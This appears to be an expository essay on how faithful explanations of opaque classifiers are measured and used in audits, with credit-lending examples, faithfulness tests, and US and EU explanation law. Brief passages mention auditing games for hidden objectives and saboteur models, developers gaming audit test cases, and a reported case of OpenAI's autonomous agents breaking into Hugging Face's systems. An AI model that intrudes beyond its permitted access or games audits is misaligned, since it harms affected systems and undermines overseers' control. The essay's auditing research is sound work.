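# Faithful explanations of opaque models and how to audit models with them

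## What makes an explanation faithful, and why a convincing one can mislead

Machine-learning models help to decide who gets a loan and who waits in jail for trial. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that people cannot follow their decisions by reading their parameters, the numbers learned in training. The field of explainable AI tries to describe the decisions of such models, also known as black boxes, in terms people can understand. Its methods produce scores for each input, short lists of rules, altered inputs or plain sentences. An explanation in any of these forms is a claim about the model and can be false. Someone who wants to judge whether a model deserves trust therefore needs to know how faithful the explanation is, meaning how accurately it represents the model.

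Suppose a lender screens loan applications with a classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into classes. The classifier has a few million parameters. It takes in each applicant's income, debts, years in the current job, postcode and dozens of other facts, and returns "approve" or "refuse". In training, it picked up an unwanted rule of refusing people largely by postcode, which in this city is closely correlated with ethnicity. When a refused applicant asks why, the lender's software prints that her debts are too high for her income.

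The printed reason is plausible, since any loan officer might have given it, but it is unfaithful, because the classifier would have refused her even if she had no debts. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its decision. Later work mostly follows these definitions. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper gives the example of a text generator that learns from explanations people have written. It becomes good at producing similar explanations, but nothing in its training ties them to the model's decision.

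Fidelity is a narrower property, and it applies when the explanation can itself make predictions. Suppose a consultant sums up the classifier in a few rules about debt and income. Run the rules and the classifier on the same 10,000 applications; if they agree on 9,800, the rules have a fidelity of 98%. For an explanation $E$, a black box $B$ and applicants $x$ who arrive with distribution $p$, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, define it in effect as

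$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}(E(x) \neq B(x))\big].$$

Some authors use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" as synonyms. That is unfortunate, because the two can come apart badly.

### What an explanation can be faithful to

An explanation may cover one decision or the whole model. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 methods, calls the first kind local and the second global. The applicant wants a local explanation of her refusal. A regulator deciding whether the lender may use the classifier at all needs a global explanation, or a great many local ones, because a correct account of one refusal doesn't show how the classifier treats other applicants.

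Researchers also disagree about what a faithful explanation should match. Jacovi and Goldberg say it should match the model's reasoning process. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead proposes that it should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. By this behavioural standard, "refused because of her postcode" is faithful if people who read it can better predict the answer she would get at another address, even if they don't know how the network computes it.

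The behavioural standard is easier to check and is enough for much of what a credit regulator cares about. But *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer who knows the tests can alter the model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Inspecting the model's internals can also mislead, because what a model encodes may differ from what it uses, as Lyu and colleagues warn. An auditor might be able to recover an applicant's ethnicity from the classifier's internal numbers even though the decision does not depend on it.

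### From explanation to verdict

If a faithful explanation shows that a lender's decision depended on postcode, an auditor can conclude that it did and that the lender has a problem. This conclusion doesn't depend on how convincing the explanation looks.

Suppose we know only that the printed reason, debt, is plausible. The software would have printed the same sentence whether the classifier relied on debt or on postcode, so its plausibility is no evidence of which one the classifier used. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier work on a more extreme case, in which an explanation method's output stays the same after researchers replace the model's parameters with random ones. Such a method explains nothing about the model, even if its output looks sensible.

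A bad-looking reason from an unfaithful method is not evidence either, and an auditor who relies on it may condemn a sound model. When a faithful explanation shows a good reason, it is evidence only about the decisions it covers, which may be those for this applicant or for applicants like her.

Jacovi and Goldberg give an example from criminal justice. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here.

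### Jacovi and Goldberg's account

By 2020, researchers were testing explanations for faithfulness, but each paper tended to use its own test. Jacovi and Goldberg found that these tests rely on three assumptions, none of which they fully endorse.

- The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Fidelity rests on this: an explanation that gives different outputs from the model cannot be faithful to it.
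- Under the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If two nearly identical applicants are both refused, and the method blames debt for one and job history for the other, the method is suspect.
- The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Tests that delete the supposedly important parts and watch for a change in the output depend on it.

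The last of these already seems doubtful for the lender, because what a given debt means depends on the borrower's income.

Their advice on evaluation is stricter than common practice. People should not rate explanations for faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Evaluators also should not compare explanations with reasons that people have marked as correct, because a method must explain the model's mistakes too. Finally, evaluators should test any claim that a model is interpretable by design, rather than accept it on reputation.

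They even rule out better decisions by users as evidence that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached its answers.

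Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing. An explanation loses information by simplifying, so on some inputs it will differ from what the model does. Critics can therefore always find a counterexample, and no method meets a strict standard. Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, either for each model and task or for each region of the inputs. A method might be reliable for the lender's salaried applicants but poor for the self-employed, and an auditor could still use it for the salaried ones. This proposal has held up better than any particular way of measuring faithfulness. Lyu and colleagues found no consensus on measurement in 2024, and Sun's Copenhagen doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still suggests that no single metric suffices across tasks.

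### Should explanations be plausible at all?

Plausibility has nonetheless been a popular criterion for evaluating explanations. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, making it the most common of the review's twelve criteria. Researchers usually measure it by the overlap between the features a person marks as important and those the explanation marks.

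The paper's central objection is that this compares the explanation with the wrong thing. A credit classifier should match the facts about who repays, but an explanation of it should match the classifier, including its flaws. A human loan officer's reasons are the wrong standard because they explain only how the officer decides.

A second objection applies even to fairly faithful methods. If developers favour the method with the most convincing output, whether or not the model is right, they also make the model's errors more convincing. The paper proves that when the plausibility of explanations is unrelated to correctness, a person who uses it to decide whether to accept or override the model can never be more accurate than the better of the person alone and the model alone. This is because plausibility then doesn't help the person tell which answers to override.

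*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation criteria, includes plausibility because explanations that fit people's expectations are easier to accept and interpret. The first reason fits audits poorly, since an audit is supposed to determine whether acceptance is warranted. Ease of interpretation does matter, because a regulator gains nothing from a faithful explanation they can't understand.

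But an explanation can be readable without being plausible. The 2023 critique gives the example of a classifier that recognises bees by the flowers around them. A heat map alone may leave the viewer puzzled, but with a caption naming the flower, anyone can see what the model is doing and that it is wrong. "Refused because of her postcode" is also easy to understand, and readers can see that it is a bad reason.

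Jacovi and Goldberg themselves soon conceded that faithfulness is not enough. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) examines systems in which a selector picks some words from a text and a predictor decides from those words alone. The selected words seem faithful by construction, because nothing else reached the predictor. Yet the selector can make the decision itself and encode it in its choice of words, for instance by choosing words near the start for one answer and near the end for the other. To test for such signals, they trained another model to guess the system's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, it was right 69% of the time for one system, where chance is 50%. As they note, this does not prove that the predictor used the signal, but nothing prevented it from doing so.

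Suppose the first stage of the lender's model forwards only the applicant's phone number to trigger a refusal. "The decision used only her phone number" would be true but useless to her. The paper's remedy is to require that an explanation convey information in the way its reader will interpret it. One design that meets this requirement decides on the full text, then picks out words and checks that those words alone produce the same decision. Readers can safely take the words as supporting evidence. The paper firmly rejects plausibility as the remedy, because people who understand the steps the model took can judge whether those steps were reasonable.

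### High fidelity and misplaced trust

Fidelity, unlike plausibility, can be computed without asking people for their opinion, but Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead. Let $x_1$ be a score for an applicant's finances and $x_2$ a score for her postcode, and suppose the two are equal for every real applicant. The classifier approves when $x_2 \geq 0$, but the explanation gives the rule as $x_1 \geq 0$. The two rules agree on every real applicant, so fidelity is 100%, even though the explanation has replaced a forbidden reason with a respectable one. The danger remains when the scores are not exactly equal, as long as the permitted features allow a close reconstruction of the forbidden one.

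This is also a counterexample to the model assumption, at least if "the same predictions" means predictions that match for the people who actually apply. The predictions differ for an invented applicant with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, whom the rule would approve and the classifier would refuse.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether people would be misled. They recruited 47 law students, all with at least some familiarity with bail decisions, and asked which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should or should not use. The students most clearly wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States to build a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted included. They also prepared three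 high-fidelity explanations of the model.

Forty-one of the students took part in the main test. Each saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, chosen at random, with a warning that explanations showed correlations, not causes. They then said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender shown | Jail and court record shown | Fidelity | Would deploy |
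|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted facts | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The model was the same in every row. Fidelity hardly varied among the explanations, and participants had the least trust in the one with the highest fidelity. Their trust depended on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation, and their written reasons confirm this. Each group had only about ten people, so one answer shifts a figure by roughly ten percentage points, and the participants were law students rather than judges. Still, a gap between 10% and 70% or more is hard to attribute to chance alone.

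The remaining six students could instead explore various explanations of the model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result fits the example of the invented applicant above. A misleading explanation remains convincing as long as people can't ask questions it wasn't designed to answer.

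### What the auditor may see

The questions an auditor can ask depend on what access the model's owner grants. The access levels below follow Casper and colleagues, with gradient access listed separately because many explanation methods need it.

- **Outputs only (black-box).** The auditor submits applications, real or invented, and reads the answers.
- **Some internal information (grey-box).** The owner also reveals, say, the probability behind each answer or some of the activations, the numbers the network computes at one layer.
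- **Gradients.** These measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input or parameter. An owner can let auditors compute them on its own machines without letting them copy the model.
- **Full parameters (white-box).** The auditor can inspect everything inside the model and train it further.

Casper and colleagues treat access to training data, source code and internal test results as a separate category, which they call outside-the-box access. An owner may share a model's parameters but withhold its training data.

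*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it yields evidence about the system in use. Casper and colleagues think a rigorous audit needs more. How much access is enough seems to depend on what the auditor is looking for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their resources. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than internal access when the task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Internal access was decisive when the task was to detect whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Both tasks used small target classifiers made for the experiment, so the relative value of these resources may differ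 in an audit of a real lender.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers of the most advanced AI systems decide how much access outside auditors get, and often allow only black-box access. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Three outside researchers then had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions, but could not query the main model involved.

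Researchers can test auditors with an auditing game, in which one team trains a known defect into a model and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, three of four teams succeeded, and the fourth was the only team without the training data. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues mixed two harmless models with three defective ones to test for false alarms as well, and their auditor sorted all five correctly.

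## Choosing a test of faithfulness

Researchers have proposed more tests of explanations than any auditor could run. *Unifying VXAI* gathered 362 publications that introduce or use such tests, sorted the tests into 41 groups, and found no agreed protocol for choosing among them. Most tests of faithfulness change the input and compare the model's new output with what the explanation implied. These tests can still disagree about the same explanation of the same decision, so the auditor's choice of test partly determines the verdict.

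### Three tests that can disagree

Let $x$ be an input and $s(x)$ the score, usually a probability, that the model gives to the class it predicts for $x$. An explanation may be a feature attribution $\phi$, which gives every feature a number, or a set $R$ of the features that supposedly mattered.

Infidelity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019), is a test for attributions:

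$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution $\mu$ that the tester picks. The product $\phi^\top I$ is the drop in score that the attribution predicts for that change, and the bracketed term is the actual drop. An attribution does better on this test the more accurately it predicts the size of the drop, and a result of zero means its predictions are perfect.

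DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) introduced the other two in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that select words from a text as their reasons:

$$\text{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

The input $x^{R}$ keeps only the selected words, and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the text without them. A lower sufficiency score is better because it means the selected words can support the decision by themselves, while a higher comprehensiveness score is better because it means the decision depends on those words. Attributions can also be tested this way if the tester treats the highest-scoring features as the selection.

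Suppose a classifier reads the film review "great, not bad" and gives it a positive score of 0.9. One explanation of this score is the word "great" and another is "not".

| Explanation | Score with only that word | Sufficiency (low is better) | Score without that word | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 ("not bad") | 0 |
| "not" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 ("great, bad") | 0.3 |

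Sufficiency ranks "great" higher and comprehensiveness ranks "not" higher, and both are correct. The word "great" is enough on its own for a positive verdict, while "not" isn't. But the classifier can do without "great" because "not bad" also gives a positive verdict, whereas removing "not" leaves "bad" to lower the score.

This review also exposes a problem with infidelity. Deleting "great" leaves the score unchanged, so its attribution should be 0. Deleting "not" lowers the score by 0.3, so "not" should get 0.3. Deleting "not bad" leaves the score unchanged, so "bad" should get −0.3 to cancel out "not". But these attributions imply that deleting "great" and "bad" together will raise the score by 0.3, while that deletion actually lowers it by 0.4. No set of numbers fits all four deletions, so which attribution scores best depends on how often the tester tries each deletion.

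Negation is awkward for any method that treats words separately, but the disagreement also arises without it. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) built a four-feature model whose score never falls when a feature is added. The full input scores 20, and infidelity is computed here by removing one feature at a time.

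| Attribution for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each test. The one with a perfect infidelity score ranks last on the other two tests, because feature 1 matters a lot when the other features are present but very little when only feature 2 is.

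### Inputs the model has never seen

All three tests query the model on inputs with pieces missing. The classifier's score of 0.5 for the one-word film review "not" may reflect only the lack of similar reviews in its training data. The same problem arises with a photograph partly covered by grey squares, or a loan application with the income set to zero and the mortgage left in place. When the score falls, the tester can't tell whether the model has lost information it was using or is reacting to an unusual input.

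Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed a remedy in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), uses an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance. It replaces the top-ranked share with an uninformative value, trains a new network on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network has seen such images in training, a fall in accuracy can't be due to the images being unfamiliar. If the method found informative pixels, accuracy should fall further than when the same share of pixels is replaced at random. Many popular methods did no better than random choice, and only certain methods that combine many noisy attributions of the same image did better.

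The drawback of retraining is that the test no longer examines the original model. Suppose an auditor deletes the postcode from the lender's data and trains a new classifier. The new classifier may infer the neighbourhood from the applicant's bank branch and lose almost no accuracy. ROAR would rate postcode as unimportant, although the lender's classifier rejects people because of it. ROAR measures how much the removed features add to what the remaining data provides. That is useful for comparing explanation methods over many models, but an auditor has to judge one particular model.

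Retraining also lets a model use hidden signals, like the word positions that gave away the answer in the earlier example. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) showed that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class of an image. For example, a network trained on bird pictures with bird-shaped holes may classify them very well. The paper's method replaces the missing pixels with a noisy blend of their neighbours, which makes the hole harder to detect and removes the need to retrain.

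Another approach is to train the model from the start on inputs with some features masked, so that masked inputs are not unfamiliar to it when it is tested. Hase, Xie and Bansal proposed this for text classifiers in 2021. A model's owner can do this before release, but an outside auditor can't, because they receive a finished model. For the loan application, the auditor's best option is probably to replace the deleted value with values from real applicants who are otherwise similar. This keeps the input realistic, but if nearly all those applicants share the deleted value, the replacement will usually be identical to the original and test very little.

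### Randomising the model

A cruder check changes the model and leaves the input alone. If an explanation describes what a model has learned, destroying that learning should change the explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which left nothing about the classes to learn, and compared their heat maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

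Some methods passed, including heat maps of the plain gradients. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that produces crisper pictures, failed because its maps hardly changed when the upper layers became random. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained network. They had looked convincing because people recognise objects by their edges.

The auditor could check the lender's explanation software by running it on a scrambled copy of the classifier. If the software still prints "debts too high for income", that explanation never depended on the classifier. Running this check on the lender's own model requires full access, though a similar model trained for the purpose would also expose a method that ignores the classifier.

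Passing the check, however, is weak evidence that a method is faithful. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that uninformative, noise-like maps easily get high scores, since noise differs from one run to the next. They also found that a sound method's maps may change less than expected, because parts of a network that respond strongly to an image tend to keep influencing the network's output even after the layers above them are randomized. The check can therefore rule out a method whose maps barely change, but it cannot rank the methods that remain.

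### How reliable the tests are

Checking a faithfulness test requires an explanation already known to be right or wrong. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) used a weak version of this check in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, counting how often each test scored an explanation from a reasonable method above a random one. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best, and needed fewer queries to the model than the other tests. But an auditor usually has to compare two reasonable explanations, which is harder than telling a reasonable one from a random one.

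Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2025) checked existing tests more strictly in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*. They gave the tests perfect explanations of decision trees, which are simple enough that the correct explanation of each output can be read off directly. In two experiments, each with 52,000 synthetic images, every test gave these explanations less than a perfect score, and the best test was off by about 30%. They concluded that current tests are not reliable enough for real use. The size of the error may well differ for a neural network, because decision trees change their output in jumps and the images were artificial. But nobody can measure the error for a large network, because there is no perfect explanation to check against.

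Graph neural networks classify networks of connected items, such as molecules. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) found that explanations of these models can do well on one test of faithfulness and badly on another. They also proved that for some of these models a perfectly faithful explanation is completely uninformative, because a small change anywhere in the graph alters the output, so the explanation has to include the whole graph. This result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's case for measuring degrees of faithfulness.

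A large difference between two explanations' scores on a suitable test is some evidence that the better-scoring one is more faithful, and stronger evidence if the difference remains when the tester fills in missing features another way. But an auditor shouldn't treat a score from any of these tests as a measurement like a thermometer reading.

### Matching the test to the claim

Suppose the reliability problems were solved. The disagreement over "great, not bad" would remain, because all the numbers in that example were exact. Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to deal with it. They describe a test by three choices: which comparisons to make, what counts as agreement between the model and the explanation, and how to add up the results. In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation $e$ is

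$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big],$$

where $\nu$ supplies the comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ assesses the model's response to each, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments. They rewrote eight existing tests in this form and proved that each rewritten test ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

| Test | Comparisons | What counts as agreement | How it adds up |
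|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | The attribution predicts the change in score | Mean squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, all the same size, replaced with baseline values | Sets with larger attributions cause larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features deleted | The score drops | One comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Features replaced, highest-ranked first | The score drops early | Mean over steps |
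| Prediction gap, important features | Highest-ranked features disturbed | The score moves, up or down | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Everything else deleted | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion | Pixels restored to a blurred image, highest-ranked first | The score recovers early | Mean over steps |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | All other features disturbed | The score stays put | Mean |

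Small differences in the table can matter a lot. Comprehensiveness counts only drops in the score, while the prediction gap on important features counts movement in either direction. Suppose an explanation of a refusal includes the applicant's long employment, which actually counted in her favour. Removing it makes the refusal more certain, so the explanation would do better on the prediction gap and worse on comprehensiveness. Comprehensiveness is the better test for an explanation meant to give reasons against her.

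According to Shanklin and colleagues, the tests differ because the same explanation can be read in more than one way. A list of words may mean that the decision depends on those words, or that those words alone would have been enough to produce it. An attribution may be a prediction about the score or just a ranking. Each reading calls for a different test, and the right reading depends only on how people will use the explanation. If they are right, it is futile to look for one correct test and careless to pick a test because it is popular.

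The paper argues that the tests share a single standard of accuracy, the model's behaviour, and differ only in detail. This seems right for the tests in the table, but they share that standard partly because the framework admits only tests that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs. It excludes ROAR and any test that looks inside the network, so it does not settle whether explanations should match a model's reasoning or only its behaviour.

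It also covers only attributions and selected features. Other kinds of explanation have their own tests. For example, simulatability gain measures how much better an observer predicts a language model's behavior after reading the model's explanation. For counterfactuals, an energy-based score measures how far the counterfactual lies from the inputs a classifier associates with the target class.

### Reasons on a US credit notice

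American credit law is one setting in which someone must make these choices. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, a lender that refuses an applicant must send her a notice of the principal reasons. Telling her that she fell short of a qualifying score isn't enough. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and forbids the lender to leave out any principal reason. Congress hoped that lenders who had to explain themselves would discriminate less. That can only work if the notice is faithful, since a lender could otherwise give "debt" as the reason when it had refused the applicant because of her postcode.

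The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that this duty applies fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew the statement in 2025 along with much of its other guidance. In 2026 it also removed from Regulation B the effects test, which could make a practice unlawful because of its results rather than its intent. Shanklin and colleagues point out that neither step changed the duty to send accurate notices.

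They examine a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed in 2022 and that the bank later applied to patent. It groups related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history. It then compares her with a reference applicant whom the model approves, and divides the difference between their scores among the factors. It switches the factors from the reference values to hers in every possible order, and averages each factor's effect on the score. This average is a Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing up a joint result. The factors with the largest shares go on the notice.

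Shanklin and colleagues worked out which test of faithfulness this procedure implicitly maximises. The tester repeatedly picks a random group of factors, $D$, and replaces their values with those of the reference applicant. For a notice $N$, the test is a correlation:

$$\text{faithfulness}(N) = \text{Corr}\big(\text{fall}(D),\ \text{share}_N(D)\big).$$

Here $\text{fall}(D)$ is the resulting fall in the model's log-odds that the applicant will default, and $\text{share}_N(D)$ is the fraction of the notice's factors that $D$ includes. A notice scores well if replacing more of its factors tends to go with a larger fall in predicted risk. The random choice of $D$ favours groups that contain a single factor or all but one. The bank's notice always gets the highest possible score on this test, so its score is no evidence in its favour until someone has justified the test.

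The choice of reference applicant needs to be justified first. The bank's researchers illustrated their method with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every feature, but the method allows other profiles. Suppose a refused applicant has an eight-year credit history, applicants who barely pass have seven years, and the strongest have twenty. Comparing her with the strongest applicants may make her short history look like a main reason for the refusal, but it isn't what separates her from approval.

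Shanklin and colleagues argue that a refused applicant should be compared with a reference applicant close to the approval line, for three reasons. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused her instead of approving her. The official interpretation gives two methods as examples, and one of them compares her with people at or just above the passing score. And the law is meant to help her see where she fell short. Their argument is persuasive, but the rules do not require this reference, since the other example compares her with all applicants.

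They find no such answer for factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but only when both are present. Late payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 each to the short history and the heavy credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower her log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender had that figure wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

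One could therefore rank factors by the effect of correcting each alone, but this can miss factors that matter. If the model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking gives neither factor any weight. The same problem arose with "great" and "not bad", where either phrase could have the effect without the other. Regulation B doesn't settle which method to use, because it prescribes no single method and does not require the lender to describe how a factor counted. Splitting the effect between the factors avoids counting it twice, while correcting them one at a time is more useful to someone looking for an error in her file. An auditor can at least compute both rankings and see how many refused applicants would receive different reasons.

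### Duties in European law

European law comes closer to choosing a test. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough.

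The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access.

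The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must be faithful, and the court's suggestion offers a way to test this by changing the data and seeing whether the result changes. In the American example, an explanation of this kind would name heavy credit use if a fall of 4 is enough for approval. But the ruling doesn't require this form of explanation, and it doesn't specify which changes to the data a company should consider.

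Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems a second right, to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, notes that these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc concludes that it matters only to people whom the data protection rules leave without an explanation. An applicant might be in that position if a loan officer made the real decision after looking at the classifier's output.

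Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, but its practical force is uncertain. In July 2026 the European Union postponed three sections of the Act to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is not in those sections, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk are, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. A refused applicant who invokes Article 86 before December 2027 may therefore face an argument over whether the lender's classifier legally counts as high-risk yet. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the later date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption would let a private lender keep an old classifier outside Article 86 as long as it makes no significant design changes.

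## Counterfactual examples that show what a classifier has learned

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that makes the model give a different, specified output. An example is "With €4,000 less debt, the classifier would have approved you", which anyone who can query the classifier can check. The EU Court of Justice suggested giving a refused customer this kind of explanation, by telling them to what extent different data would have changed the result. But a single refusal has a great many true counterfactuals, and they can give very different impressions of what the classifier has learned.

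### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed choosing the counterfactual closest to the original input. Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters while the data stay fixed. Their search does the reverse, keeping the parameters fixed and adjusting the input. For an input $x$, a model $f$ and a desired output $y'$, it looks for the altered input $x'$ that solves

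$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \ \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x').$$

The squared term is the gap between the model's output and the desired one, and $d$ measures how far the input has moved. In practice, the software solves for $x'$ repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ each time, until the output is close enough to $y'$.

The choice of counterfactual then depends on the distance $d$. The paper recommends dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature usually varies, and adding up the results. This tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

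One of the paper's examples shows how much the counterfactual depends on the way distance is measured. A small neural network, trained on data known to produce models biased against Black students, predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. The researchers asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. For one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the nearest counterfactual under a plain squared distance was a white student with a grade average of 5.3, far outside the normal range. When they adjusted the distance for how much each feature varies, the nearest was a white student with a grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4.

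Both counterfactuals change the student's race, which is evidence that race affects the model's prediction. If it didn't, the search could have left race unchanged and found a counterfactual closer to the original student. But as Wachter and colleagues warn, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because a smaller change to something else may have been enough to alter the prediction. Similarly, a lender can't show that its classifier ignores postcodes by producing a counterfactual that mentions only debt.

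### Three ways to turn a 9 into a 7

The smallest change to an image that alters a classifier's answer is often too small to see. Wachter and colleagues noted that their search for counterfactuals is almost the same as the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that people don't notice, even though the classifier's answer changes. Such images seem to lie just outside the set of real images. A counterfactual should therefore come from a nearby world that is also a "possible world", and they thought more research was needed before anyone relied on counterfactuals for images.

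*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023, published at AAAI 2024), by Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues at TU Delft and the bank ING, shows what can go wrong with counterfactuals. The researchers trained a simple network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until it classified more than 90% of test images correctly. They then used three methods to alter an image of a 9, which the network had recognised, so that the network would classify it as a 7.

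- The smallest-change search produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9.
- A method that Schut and colleagues published in 2021, which keeps changing whichever pixels most increase the classifier's confidence, produced what looked like an adversarial example.
- REVISE, a method that uses a second model to keep the image realistic, produced something much more like a handwritten 7.

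The classifier gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7. A counterfactual predicts only that the model will give a particular output for a particular input, so any counterfactual that reaches its target has perfect fidelity. Fidelity therefore can't rank these three, even though someone who saw only the third would think much better of the classifier than someone who saw only the first.

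### Realism from a second model

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues introduced REVISE in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (2019). They wanted to give people recourse, meaning changes a person could make to get a better decision, and a profile that no real client has is useless for that.

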